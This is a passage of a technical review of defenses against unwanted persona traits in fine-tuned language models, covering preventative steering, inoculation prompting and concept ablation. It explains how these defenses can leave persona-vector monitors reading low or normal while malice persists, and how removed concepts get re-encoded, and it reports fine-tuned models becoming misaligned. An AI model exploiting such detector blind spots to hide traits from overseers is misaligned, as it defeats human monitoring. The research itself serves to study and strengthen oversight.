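Forcing the gradient's sign is not a practical defense, because the model produced gibberish when the researchers kept forcing the gradient against the trait for three passes through the data. Steering with ε = 100 or more also produced gibberish. At ordinary steering strengths, the pressure against the trait weakens as the weights offset the vector, whereas forcing the sign pushes the activations the same way at every step, however far they have already moved.

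The gradient cosine is still a useful way to judge a vector before training, and it takes little compute. It correctly predicted that the evil vector would protect against sycophancy but the sycophancy vector would not protect against evil. With ε = 5, the evil vector lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector lowered evil only from 91.7 to 81.4. However, the size of the shift was a poor predictor of the strength of the defense across traits and models.

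### Putting the trait in the prompt instead

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea without changing the activations directly. The developer adds an instruction such as "You always speak in Spanish." to the training examples and omits it after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When the training data included that instruction, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Training with an instruction that described the assistant as malicious and evil greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets.

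Tan and colleagues attribute this to the instruction making the trait less surprising, which leaves less for the weights to learn. In support, a prompt that relied on an invented association worked only after the model had learned it. Grant and colleagues compared the two methods on their malicious data, randomly choosing one of three inoculation prompts for each example.

| | No defense | Preventative steering, ε = 2 | Inoculation, three prompts |
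|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score after training | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Loss before training | 3.703 | 3.968 | 3.358 |
| Gradient cosine with the evil vector | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 0.0023 |
| Change in an already malicious model, relative to no defense | 0 | −61.0 | −0.7 |
| Evil score after one pass, gradient intact | 90.0 | 23.6 | 1.2 |
| Evil score after one pass, component along the vector removed | 89.6 | 43.2 | 1.1 |

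Inoculation fits the simple explaining-away account better than steering does, because it lowers the loss and brings the push toward evil close to zero without reversing it. The account also explains why prompts did little for the already malicious model, which predicts malicious text well without them. Removing the gradient's component along the evil vector had no effect on inoculation's defense, so the defense must work through something other than that component.

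The evil score after full training was 1.7 with a single fixed prompt and 75.7 with ten prompts. In a model that was already moderately malicious, with a score of 34.3, single prompts left the score 4.8 points lower on average than further training without a defense, compared with 28.2 points lower for steering.

Inoculation does not add the persona vector during training, so the vector could serve as a held-out detector. Its independence needs checking, however, because the inoculation prompts in these experiments came from the same instructions that elicited the malicious responses used to compute the evil vector.

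Inoculation can also leave a model with a trait that certain prompts still trigger. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could still bring out broad misalignment, even though that sentence had not appeared in training. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Riché, Tan and colleagues brought out the suppressed trait with prompts that negated the inoculation prompt or only shared its keywords. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites evidence that fixed training prompts can make wanted traits depend on features of the prompt too.

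Preventative steering can also leave some of a trait tied to the training context. When Grant and colleagues replaced the system prompt used in training with the model's default one, the evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 for the steered model and from 31.6 to 1.2 for the inoculated model, but by only 6.7 points for the undefended model. A developer who tested either defended model only under the default prompt would therefore have missed most of the remaining evil behavior.

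Steering has an advantage when the model won't follow the inoculation prompt. Riché and colleagues tested three such cases, including hate speech that the model refuses to write. Preventative steering performed well in two of them, while inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods. They propose training a separate adapter to show the unwanted trait, attaching it during fine-tuning and discarding it afterwards, which worked in all three cases. Across nine setups, their adapters on average gave better tradeoffs between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping a wanted one, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell how much better.

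### Traits that steering fails to prevent

Preventative steering failed most clearly on hallucination. On Qwen2.5-7B, Grant and colleagues found that steering with ε = 9 lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0, while inoculation lowered it to 60.7. Adding the vector did reverse the gradient, so reversing the gradient does not guarantee protection. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, steering with ε = 3 lowered the score only from 99.2 to 98.5. In that model, the gradient pointed away from the hallucination vector even without steering, although the model clearly learned the trait from the data.

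Preventative steering worked better in the new-facts experiment, where it returned hallucination to its original level. That training set contained true facts rather than invented answers, and the researchers steered at every layer instead of one. Either difference could explain the better result.

The method also depends on finding a good vector, and the standard way of finding one failed for evil on Qwen3-4B. None of the model's 1,000 responses to the malicious instructions counted as evil, because it refused nearly all of them. The resulting direction separated refusals from ordinary answers and gave no protection. Grant and colleagues got a working vector by running Qwen3-4B on malicious responses that a larger model had written, and steering with it lowered the evil score from 90.4 to 42.2. On Llama-3.1-8B, even ε = 6 left a score of 55.8. The method did far better on traits of style,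 and on Qwen2.5-7B it completely blocked pirate speech, Spanish and capital letters.

### Harmless traits learned from the same data

Strong steering can also stop the model from learning things the developer wants it to learn. Grant and colleagues measured this by rewriting the malicious answers in capital letters. An ideal defense would keep the model from learning the malice but still let it learn to write in capitals.

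| Training condition | Evil score | Share of letters capitalized |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Steering, ε = 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Steering, ε = 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Steering, ε = 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Steering, ε = 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| Inoculation, three prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| Inoculation, one prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

No setting came close to removing all of the malice while keeping all of the capitalization. When either method removed about two thirds of the malice, it also removed roughly half of the capitalization, and settings that removed nearly all of the malice removed almost all of the capitalization too. The drop from 93 to 79 percent accuracy on new facts in the earlier experiment is a milder case of the same problem. An MMLU score would not reveal either loss.

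The tradeoff depends on the trait and the training recipe. When capitalization was the unwanted trait and Spanish the harmless one, steering with ε = 1 blocked capitalization and left Spanish almost untouched, while inoculation suppressed both. But Tan and colleagues used a different recipe, which computes the loss only on the response and trains for one pass at a higher learning rate. With that recipe, a Spanish inoculation prompt on translated answers left 98 percent of the capitalization. These results don't show that either method is more selective in general.

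### Effects on refusal

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether preventative steering changes how readily a model refuses harmful requests. They fine-tuned two Qwen models and a Llama model on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. Refusal changed a great deal, while MMLU scores varied by a few points at most and coherence stayed level or rose slightly.

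With the hallucination vector, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench test fell sharply as the strength rose from 0 to 3:

| Model | Successful harmful requests, no steering | Strength 3 | Hallucination score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

Most of the improvement came at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96 on every model. So the vector affected refusal much more than the trait it was meant to control. This is probably because a hallucinating model answers when it should admit it doesn't know, so the hallucination vector may contain a general readiness to answer. Training that offsets the vector would then make the model decline more often. The hallucination data had also made the models much more compliant than the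 sycophancy data had, so steering may mostly have undone damage from the fine-tuning.

Sycophancy steering had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, the success rate on HarmBench rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent, while compliance with unsafe prompts on another test, XSTest, fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 percent. On the larger Qwen model, the HarmBench rate ended where it started and XSTest compliance rose from 42 to 59 percent. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise. The fall on HarmBench under hallucination steering is less likely to be noise, since it appeared in all three models. A developer who steers against one trait therefore has reason to retest the detectors for refusal and harmfulness as well as the one for that trait.

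## What a persona vector reads after preventative steering

After ordinary fine-tuning, a persona vector is a fairly good guide to how much of a trait a model has picked up. Anthropic tested this in *Persona vectors* by fine-tuning models on datasets that taught evil, sycophancy or hallucination to different degrees. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers averaged the activations at the last prompt token over a set of evaluation questions, subtracted the original model's average, and projected the difference onto the persona vector. A judge model separately scored the responses for the trait. Across the fine-tuned models, the projection correlated with the trait score at 0.76 to 0.97, depending on the trait and the base model.

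A different trait's vector still gave correlations of 0.34 to 0.86. Bad traits often occur together, so each vector partly measures general misbehavior. A correlation across models is also weak evidence that the vector can pick out a single model's bad responses. When Anthropic changed only the prompts, not the weights, the readout correlated with the trait score at 0.75 to 0.83, but most of that correlation came from the difference between prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it.

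The 0.76 to 0.97 figure comes from models trained without the vector added, so it may not hold after preventative steering. Anthropic also uses the vector before training to predict which datasets will teach the trait, by comparing the training responses with the original model's own responses along the vector. Later steering can't affect this prediction because it uses only the original model's activations.

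### A low readout with the trait still present

The most direct evidence on steered models comes from Grant and colleagues. They ran malicious training answers through four versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the original, one fine-tuned on such answers without a defense, one fine-tuned with three inoculation prompts, and one fine-tuned with preventative steering at ε = 2. They left out the prompts and the steering vector for this measurement and projected the layer 20 activations onto the unit-length evil vector. The table lists these projections alongside the evil scores of models trained with the same settings.

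| Model | Readout on malicious text, relative to the original model | Evil score of its own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.0 |
| Inoculation, three prompts | +2.2 | 31.6 |
| No defense | +5.7 | 91.7 |
| Preventative steering, ε = 2 | −7.0 | 33.3 |

The steered and inoculated models are about equally malicious, but their readouts differ by 9.2. This is larger than the gap between the readouts of the original model, which shows no malice, and the undefended model, which shows a great deal.

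If a developer calibrated the vector on the original and undefended models, each unit of readout would correspond to about 16 points on the evil score. This calibration would predict a score of 35 for the inoculated model, close to the measured 31.6, but −113 for the steered model. A line through two points is a crude calibration, and the good prediction for inoculation may be luck. For the steered model, however, the predicted change is in the wrong direction, which adjusting the slope would not fix. A developer who took a readout below the original model's as a sign that the model was safe would miss that about 30 percent of the steered model's responses scored 50 or more on questions chosen to bring out malice.

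The readouts in the table come from running all four models on the same malicious answers, whereas the evil scores come from the models' new responses to 20 other questions. Because the answers were fixed, the steered model's low readout can't be explained by it writing milder text. Steering changed how the model represents the same malicious words. These measurements don't show what the readout would be while the steered model writes a malicious answer of its own. They also can't be placed on Anthropic's correlation line, because Anthropic measured the activation at the end of the prompt.

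The low readout is a stable property of the finished model. On 100 training texts, the raw projection fell from −22.8 to −30.2 over the steered run and varied by only 0.6 during the second half of training. In the undefended run it rose to −16.8. (The raw values are negative throughout, and only the differences between models mean anything.)

### How the weights learn an offset

The one-dimensional example of preventative steering also explains the low readout. If steering adds more to the projection than fitting the data requires, the weights learn to cancel the excess. Suppose the model's projection starts at 0, fitting the data requires 10, and steering adds 12. The weights then learn −2, so the projection is −2 once the developer removes the vector. Without steering, training on the same data would have raised it to 10.

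The learned −2 is an offset for a vector that has since been removed. If this account is right, the training data should stop pushing the model along the vector in both runs once the total amount along it is right. The weights alone supply that amount in the undefended run, while the weights and the vector supply it together in the steered run. Gradient measurements by Grant and colleagues fit this account. By the end of training, the cosine between the negative gradient and the evil vector was near zero in both runs, at −0.0041 in the undefended run and −0.0040 in the steered run with the vector present.

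This explanation also fits the inoculated model. The inoculation prompts brought the push toward evil close to zero from the start, so training changed the weights little along the vector in either direction, and the readout stayed near the original model's.

Fine-tuning can teach a model something that acts like a fixed vector. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied models that pick up a preference from data with no visible connection to it. For example, a teacher model told that it loves cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a student copy fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer cats too. During training, the student's average activation shifted more and more in the same direction that the cat prompt had shifted the teacher's. Replacing the student's component along its learned direction with the original model's removed more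 than half of the acquired preference. When the teacher was instead steered with a random vector, students trained on its text learned that vector too, but acquired no recognizable trait.

In those experiments, the model that wrote the text had an extra vector and the student did not, so the student learned to add it. Preventative steering on a model's own earlier responses reverses this. The vector is present during training but was absent when the model wrote the responses, so the model should learn to subtract it. Blank and colleagues did not test this case. They found that the effect was weaker and less consistent when they updated all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter, and that it failed when they used plain gradient descent instead of an adaptive optimizer. Grant and colleagues used both a low-rank adapter and an adaptive optimizer, so an offset as clear as theirs may not appear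 in every training setup.

### Why the trait can stay above its old level

The one-dimensional example explains the readout but predicts the wrong behavior. If malice depended only on the projection along v, a model at −2 would be less malicious than the original, and its evil score would be zero. The offset does seem to have carried over into behavior for optimism, which the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already shows strongly. Fine-tuning on optimistic answers raised its optimism score from 77.7 to 88.7, while the same training with preventative steering lowered it to 67.5.

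For evil, the trait must have reached the steered model some other way. To see how, add a second coordinate to the example for u, a feature that also makes responses malicious but that the persona vector doesn't capture. Suppose malice depends on the sum of the two coordinates. The original model is at (0, 0), and it would fit the training data best at (10, 4).

- Without a defense, the weights learn (10, 4), and the sum is 14.
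- With steering, the vector supplies (12, 0) and the weights learn (−2, 4). Removing the vector leaves a readout of −2 and a sum of 2.

The steered model is then far less malicious than the undefended one but more malicious than the original, and its readout is the lowest of the three, which matches the order of the measured values. Fine-tuning does seem to cause malice in other ways too, since Grant and colleagues removed the gradient's component along the evil vector in an undefended model and barely reduced its malice.

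The missing part of the trait might also arise later in the network. The readout comes from the output of the 20th of 28 blocks. Training also changes the last eight blocks, and a projection at layer 20 can't detect any malice they learn to add. Taking the readout at every layer would help separate the two explanations, because a trait added late should show up in the last layers if the vectors there capture it.

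Grant and colleagues report that stronger steering lowered the projection and the trait score together, so the vector may still be of some use for comparing steered models with one another. But a stronger vector calls for a larger offset, which would lower the readout whether or not the steering prevents the trait. Hallucination offers a way to test this, because even steering at ε = 9 did little to prevent it. If the learned-offset account is right, a model steered at that strength should have a low hallucination readout while making things up in most of its responses.

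At extreme steering strengths, the projection no longer indicates the trait. With an earlier version of the evil vector, the raw projection ended at −862, −982 and −556 for strengths of 100, 500 and 1,000. At 5,000 it ended at +32, well above the original model's −23. All four models wrote gibberish with an evil score of at most 0.3, so the projection at 5,000 would have set off a false alarm.

### When the offset harms ranking

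If r(x) is the original readout of a response x and c(x) is the offset the weights have learned for it, the new readout is r(x) + c(x). An offset that is the same for every response makes the old threshold wrong but doesn't change how the responses rank. Whether the ranking gets worse depends on how the offset differs between malicious and harmless responses, because the gap between their average readouts changes by the difference between their average offsets.

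In the invented readouts below, the learned offset on malicious text is always −2, as in the example above.

| Offset | Malicious responses | Harmless responses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5, 4, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.94 |
| −2 on all text | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.94 |
| −2 on malicious text only | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.50 |
| −2 on malicious text, −12 on harmless text | 3, 2, 1 | −9, −10, −11 | 1.00 |

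In the third row, the model has learned to correct for the vector only in malicious text, where the vector was applied during training, and the detector does no better than chance. The fourth row shows what the loss would favor if the training data also contained harmless text. The data require no change on harmless text, but steering still adds 12, so the weights have to learn −12 to cancel it. The detector now ranks better than before. It would also do so after undefended training on the same mixture, and for the same reason, since that training would raise the malicious readouts by 10 and leave the harmless ones unchanged. If the weights cancel the vector completely on both kinds of text, the only harm steering does to the detector is that its old threshold no longer works.

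Real fine-tuning probably falls somewhere between these rows. Adding the same vector at every token should make a uniform correction easy to learn. Grant and colleagues also applied the vector and computed the loss on the ordinary user questions in the malicious dataset, so the model had some harmless text on which to learn the correction. But the steered model was far less malicious under a different system prompt, so at least some of what it learned depends on context, and the offset may too. Their projections cover only malicious text, so they can't be used to tell whether it does. Measuring projections on harmless answers to the same questions would show whether the gap between malicious and harmless answers had narrowed.

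The example also suggests an easy precaution, which is to mix harmless conversations into the data and steer on those as well. Nobody seems to have tested whether this protects the detector.

### Extracting the vector again

A developer who suspects the old vector could run the extraction procedure again on the steered model. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the original average activations with and without the trait, and let c₁ and c₀ now be the average offset vectors that training has added to each. The new persona vector is

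v′ = (μ₁ + c₁) − (μ₀ + c₀) = v + (c₁ − c₀).

If the offset is uniform, c₁ equals c₀ and the procedure returns the vector the developer already had. That vector still ranks responses as well as before, but the developer needs a new threshold, set on the steered model's activations. Extracting a new vector is useful when the offset is uneven. In the third row of the table, the average readouts of the two groups are equal, so v′ would have no component along v and would point along whatever else still distinguishes malicious responses, such as the feature u. If nothing else distinguishes them at that layer, a difference of means can't help.

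There is some reason to expect the old direction to survive. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors extracted early in training still steered the finished chat model. They concluded that post-training mostly changes how strongly a trait shows, with most of the suppression coming from training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. But no stage of that training added the persona vector to the activations, as preventative steering does.

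Extraction may also fail for lack of examples, because it relies on the model to obey instructions such as "You are an evil assistant," which safety-trained models often refuse to do. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract vectors for 53 traits from two open models. One, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any positive examples when the word "evil" appeared in its system prompt, so there was nothing to average. Preventative steering could make such refusals more common, as hallucination steering did for harmful requests in tests by Tang and colleagues. A new vector may therefore become harder to extract as the defense becomes more effective.

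Both known workarounds rely on another model. Zeng and colleagues took an evil vector from a fine-tuned variant of gpt-oss-20b and used it to steer the unmodified model. This brought out the trait, although some refusals remained in the model's written reasoning. Grant and colleagues computed a vector for Qwen3-4B from a larger model's responses. It was good enough for steering, but it describes how Qwen3-4B represents malice in text it did not write. Neither group tested its vector as a detector.

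A developer could also run the steered model's responses through the original model and apply the old vector to that model's activations. The vector and threshold would still fit because the original model has not changed. But this method can detect only what is visible in the text, so it loses the main advantage of an internal detector.

### The missing test

No one seems to have published an AUROC for the original persona vector after preventative steering, or a comparison with a vector extracted again from the steered model. Grant and colleagues report average projections, which can't show how well the vector separates individual responses with the trait from those without it. Tang and colleagues measured refusal, trait expression, coherence and general knowledge. To subtract the persona vector during generation, they used the original model, partly because the vector came from its activations,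 so they didn't test how well the vector fits a fine-tuned model.

The experiment would not be difficult to run:

1. Fine-tune copies of one model on the same malicious data with no defense, with inoculation, with preventative steering at several strengths, and with a random vector of the same length. Repeat each run with several seeds. The undefended run measures ordinary drift, and the random vector shows whether steering along any direction does similar damage.
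2. Collect a fixed set of labeled malicious and harmless responses that played no part in training or in extracting the vector, and run them through every model.
3. Sample each model's own responses to new questions and have a judge label them.
4. Score both sets with the original vector, a vector extracted again from the trained model, and a refitted probe, each tested on examples not used to fit it.
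5. Report AUROC, along with the share of malicious responses caught at the threshold chosen on the original model.

If the original vector's AUROC matches the undefended run's and only the catch rate at the old threshold falls, the offset is close to uniform and a new threshold is enough. If AUROC falls and a newly extracted vector restores it, the model now encodes the trait differently. If AUROC falls similarly in the random-vector run, the damage doesn't depend on steering with the detector's own direction.

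The model's own responses need the most care, because few of them may be malicious and the labels depend on the judge. At ε = 2, about 60 of the 200 responses that Grant and colleagues scored would count as malicious with a cutoff of 50, which is enough for a rough AUROC. At ε = 9, the average evil score is 2.8, so finding enough positives would require many more samples. Llama-3.3-70B typically scored the models about 8 points higher for evil than the judge used in the main experiments, and up to 32 points higher for models with intermediate levels of the trait. Steered models often fall in that range, so it would be wise to keep only responses on which two judges agree.

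Compute is unlikely to be an obstacle, since each of these training runs takes about 15 minutes on a single H100 GPU. The code and data are also public. Adding hallucination at ε = 9 would be especially informative because the trait still appears in most responses there and the offset should be large.

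## Removing a direction during training and where the concept goes

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) is roughly the reverse of preventative steering. It removes a direction from the activations during fine-tuning, so the model has to fit the training data without it. The two methods should affect detectors differently, because steering builds an offset along the vector into the weights, while ablation keeps training from acting along the direction. After ablation, the old detector's readings may therefore change little. However, the model could encode the concept along another direction, where the old detector would miss it.

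### Concept ablation and emergent misalignment

The main test of CAFT involved emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites a rate of 20 percent on eight selected questions, but only 6 percent on 48 questions that Betley's group had fixed in advance.

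kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, wanted a model to learn to write the insecure code without the broader misbehavior. Their procedure doesn't need any examples of that misbehavior:

1. Find candidate directions, using only the training data or a fine-tuned model's answers to ordinary chat prompts. One way is to subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these differences vary most. The other is to take latents from a sparse autoencoder.
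2. Read the texts that score highest or lowest on each candidate, and keep the candidates that represent unwanted concepts. Some of the directions they kept responded to text about illegal activities, violence or secrets.
3. Fine-tune with the chosen directions projected out of the activations on every forward pass.
4. Run the finished model normally, without the projection.

Training replaces each activation h with Ph, where P = I − VVᵀ is the projection that removes the chosen directions and the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span them. Backpropagation then multiplies the gradient by P before passing it to earlier layers. The ablated directions therefore pass no information to later layers and no training signal to earlier ones.

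CAFT with directions from principal components reduced misalignment 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, and both models still learned to write insecure code. Directions from sparse autoencoders helped less. Models trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned at the same level of code vulnerability, so the reduction was not just a result of learning less. Ablating random or top-ranked directions worked less well than ablating the ones the researchers had picked by reading.

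The same group tried CAFT on multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading cue predicted the right answer in every training example. When they reversed the cue at test time, accuracy was often near zero after ordinary fine-tuning, and CAFT raised it to nearly 100 percent in some cases. CAFT failed when they couldn't isolate the cue, as in a task that mixed questions about subject-verb agreement with questions about pronouns.

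Nadaf suppressed misalignment completely, but the model also lost the behavior it was trained on. Nadaf found the directions in the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any fine-tuning, by running identical responses through it after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one. The four main directions in which the activations differed formed the persona subspace. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmful advice, 27.7 percent of the model's answers were misaligned. Projecting out the persona subspace reduced the rate to zero, while projecting out a random four-dimensional subspace left it at 27.5 percent. A score for the narrow behavior in the training data also fell, from 0.902 to 0. This score comes from the same alignment ratings, so it would fall in any model that became better behaved overall. Giving reckless advice may also be part of the persona that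 Nadaf removed, whereas a model can probably write insecure code using other concepts.

Removing the wrong direction can increase misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes an Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct model trained on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction reduced misalignment, but ablating a direction found after training the same base model on insecure code increased it. Results in this area are also sensitive to superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that the rapid return to good behavior reported in earlier work largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. CAFT is less exposed to this problem because its comparisons use the same training data with and without the ablation.

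### Zeroing the readout or blocking the gradient

Ablation sets the readout to zero on the forward pass and blocks the gradient on the backward pass, and either change could produce the benefit. Zero is not a neutral readout in the residual stream, so ablation can move activations toward or away from a trait. Anthropic used this to explain why CAFT worked against evil and sycophancy in its tests for *Persona vectors*. The original model's readouts were negative, so raising them to zero acted as preventative steering. In the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, ablating the evil vector of Grant and colleagues would raise the average projection of malicious text from about −23 to zero.

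Later CAFT experiments tested the two effects separately in both models. In the table, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation that the later layers receive.

| Variant | Activation that later layers receive | Gradient that earlier layers receive | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ablation | Ph | Pg | Large reduction in both models |
| Projection only | Ph | g | Slightly smaller reduction in one model, none in the other |
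| Blocked gradient only | h | Pg | Most of the reduction, in the model where projection alone failed |

Preventative steering could explain the result in one model, while blocking the gradient accounts for most of it in the other. Nobody yet knows why the dominant effect differs. Perhaps zeroing the readout pushed the activations toward misalignment in the first model but not in the second. Ablating the same directions in the original models, without any training, would be a simple test of this. If the explanation is right, the model in which projection alone worked should become more misaligned.

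The direction of the push seems to matter. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24 to 51 percent, while steering with a random vector of the same length lowered it. The experiment had only one run per condition, on a 7-billion-parameter model, but the result fits the offset account, in which training would adjust the weights to add back what the steering subtracted. Replacing each readout with its average instead of zero would avoid shifting the average activation.

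Other attempts to block the gradient have had little effect. Removing the gradient's component along the evil vector barely protected the undefended model of Grant and colleagues. The source of the direction may explain the difference. The principal components in CAFT come from changes that fine-tuning made, whereas a persona vector comes from prompts and may not capture those changes. Nadaf also removed the persona subspace from the gradients of two kinds of weight matrix, and misalignment was 26.6 percent, compared with 26.7 percent without the filter. That experiment trained fewer matrices than the successful one on activations, so the two aren't directly comparable.

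Blocking the gradient may help monitoring because the model can keep using its existing representation of the concept. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes this approach. Its method finds the unwanted direction from the LoRA weight update, without labels, and then changes only the weight gradients.

### A fixed projection in a two-layer model

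Ablating a direction doesn't remove the incentive to use the concept. Fel and colleagues worked out what training does about this in a two-layer linear model. Its input x consists of some core features x_c, which the developer wants the model to use, and one unwanted feature x_u. The model computes

z = Wx, h = Pz, ŷ = wᵀh,

where W and w are trainable weights and ŷ is the prediction. P = I − AAᵀ is a fixed projection that removes the directions in A, along which the model encoded x_u when the projection began.

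Let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to ŷ. For squared error, this is the prediction minus the target. Since ŷ = wᵀPWx, a gradient step of size η changes the weights by

ΔW = −η (Pw) E[δx]ᵀ and Δw = −η PW E[δx],

where E denotes the average over the data.

Both updates are perpendicular to the removed directions, because AᵀP = 0. The old encoding of x_u therefore gets no gradient and stays exactly as it was. But W also has a column W_u that determines how x_u enters z, and this column changes by

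ΔW_u = −η (Pw) E[δx_u].

A new encoding of x_u thus grows along Pw, the part of the output weights that remains after the projection. The model already reads the core features along this direction, so the new encoding affects the prediction at once. It also starts growing immediately, because neither Pw nor E[δx_u] requires any of the new encoding to exist first. E[δx_u] is close to zero in a trained model, but it jumps when the projection removes x_u from the prediction and leaves an error that depends on x_u.

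For a worked example, take one core feature and one unwanted feature, independent of each other, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the target be 2x_c + x_u. Before the projection, the model fits this perfectly with z = (x_c, x_u) and w = (2, 1). The projection removes the second coordinate:

- The model now predicts 2x_c, so its error δ is −x_u and E[δx_u] = −1.
- The surviving output weights are Pw = (2, 0).
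- With η = 0.1, W_u changes by 0.1 × (2, 0), from (0, 1) to (0.2, 1). No other weight changes in this step.
- After the projection, the first coordinate is x_c + 0.2x_u, and the prediction is 2x_c + 0.4x_u.

One step restores 40 percent of the model's original use of x_u, and a second brings the total to about 64 percent. In general, the first step restores a coefficient of η‖Pw‖²β, where β is the unwanted feature's coefficient in the best prediction. In this example, the restored coefficient is 0.1 × 4 × 1 = 0.4.

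Fel and colleagues observed the same process, re-encoding, in a simulation. The correlation between x_u and the activation along the output's readout direction rose from 0.02 just after the projection to 0.61 later in training, while the encoding along the removed direction stayed fixed. A penalty on a fixed direction also allows re-encoding.

The example starts with a model that already uses the unwanted feature, so lifting the projection after the first step would also restore the old route, giving x_u a coefficient of 1.4, higher than the original 1. CAFT starts from a model that may represent misaligned concepts but doesn't yet rely on them for the training task. Setting w to (2, 0) in the example imitates this. The first step then gives x_u a coefficient of 0.4 with the projection and 0.5 without it, so the projection barely slows learning.

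CAFT may work as well as it does partly because a language model can probably learn to write insecure code without relying on general malice, whereas the model in the example has no substitute for x_u. If other features fit the data equally well, the error no longer depends on x_u, so there is no pressure to rebuild it. The two-layer model also has only one output. In a language model, a concept might return in a form that helps with code but doesn't change answers to unrelated questions.

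Fel and colleagues analyzed what happens when other features can partly substitute for x_u, assuming that training adjusts the model's use of every feature at the same rate. The model first compensates with core features that correlate with x_u, then slowly returns to relying on x_u itself. Suppose the core features explain 90 percent of the variance of x_u. If training stops when they compensate most, the model relies on x_u 53 percent as much as before, and only 2 percent of the extra loss caused by the projection remains. If the core features did not correlate with x_u, a model that had recovered to the same loss would rely on x_u 86 percent as much as before. Training to convergence restores full reliance in both cases, so a fixed projection suits a short fine-tuning run better than a long one.

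### What the old and new detectors read

Whether the old detector still works in the example depends on whether it reads the activation before or after the projection. After the first training step, the two give these results:

| Detector | Before the projection, z = (x_c + 0.2x_u, x_u) | After it, h = (x_c + 0.2x_u, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, along (0, 1) | Reads x_u exactly | Reads 0 for every input |
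| Refitted linear probe | Reads x_u exactly | Has a correlation of 0.20 with x_u |

Fel and colleagues test detectors on h, because that is what the rest of the model receives. The original detector is useless there, while the refitted probe's correlation rises to 0.30 after the second step and keeps growing. The refitted probe can't become perfect in this example, because x_u and x_c share the only remaining coordinate.

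A model trained with CAFT runs without the projection, so its detector would take z as input. In the example, the original detector still measures x_u perfectly from z. But its readings are the same whether or not the model has learned a second encoding, so they can't show that the intervention failed.

The consequence is probably worse for a character trait. Training can't change whether x_u is present, because x_u is a feature of the input, but fine-tuning can bring out malice in response to ordinary questions. If training raises malice only along the new direction, the old readout would stay at its original level and fail to detect that the model had become more malicious. A normal readout after ablation could therefore be as misleading as the low one that preventative steering leaves. kh4dien and colleagues report how misaligned their models were and how insecure the models' code was,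 but not whether the ablated directions could still detect misalignment.

### Residual networks

In a language model, the residual stream gives a removed concept more ways to return. Fel and colleagues extended the derivation to residual networks, with the projection after one chosen block. Training then pushes that block and every earlier block to write the unwanted feature into directions that later layers already read. Only the output matrix of the last block before the projection is guaranteed to keep its component along the removed direction. Earlier blocks can change what they write along that direction, because other blocks still read it before the projection. Blocks after the projection can write the feature back along the original direction, and attention can bring it in from other tokens. Keeping the direction out of the stream would require projecting at every later layer as well.

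They also trained a small network with one block below the projection and one above it. The best possible accuracy was 0.792 with the unwanted feature and 0.608 without it. Within 100 steps of applying a fixed projection, a refitted linear probe could read the feature perfectly from the projected activations in all five runs, and the network's accuracy returned to 0.792.

Removing the new direction as well did more damage than the original ablation. In the first 1,000 steps, it lowered accuracy to between 0.42 and 0.56, below that of a network that never had the unwanted feature. The new encoding shared a direction with core features, so the projection removed part of those too. Recomputing the projection often enough to keep up as the network rebuilds the feature can instead push the feature into a nonlinear encoding.

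The result also depended on which direction was removed. The projection removed the direction along which the average activation changed with the feature. When Fel and colleagues instead removed the direction of a least-squares probe, another linear probe could still read the feature perfectly, and accuracy stayed at 0.79. Although this was the best direction for detecting the feature, removing it left the network's encoding usable, so the network didn't need to rebuild it.

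### Ablated behaviors that return in language models

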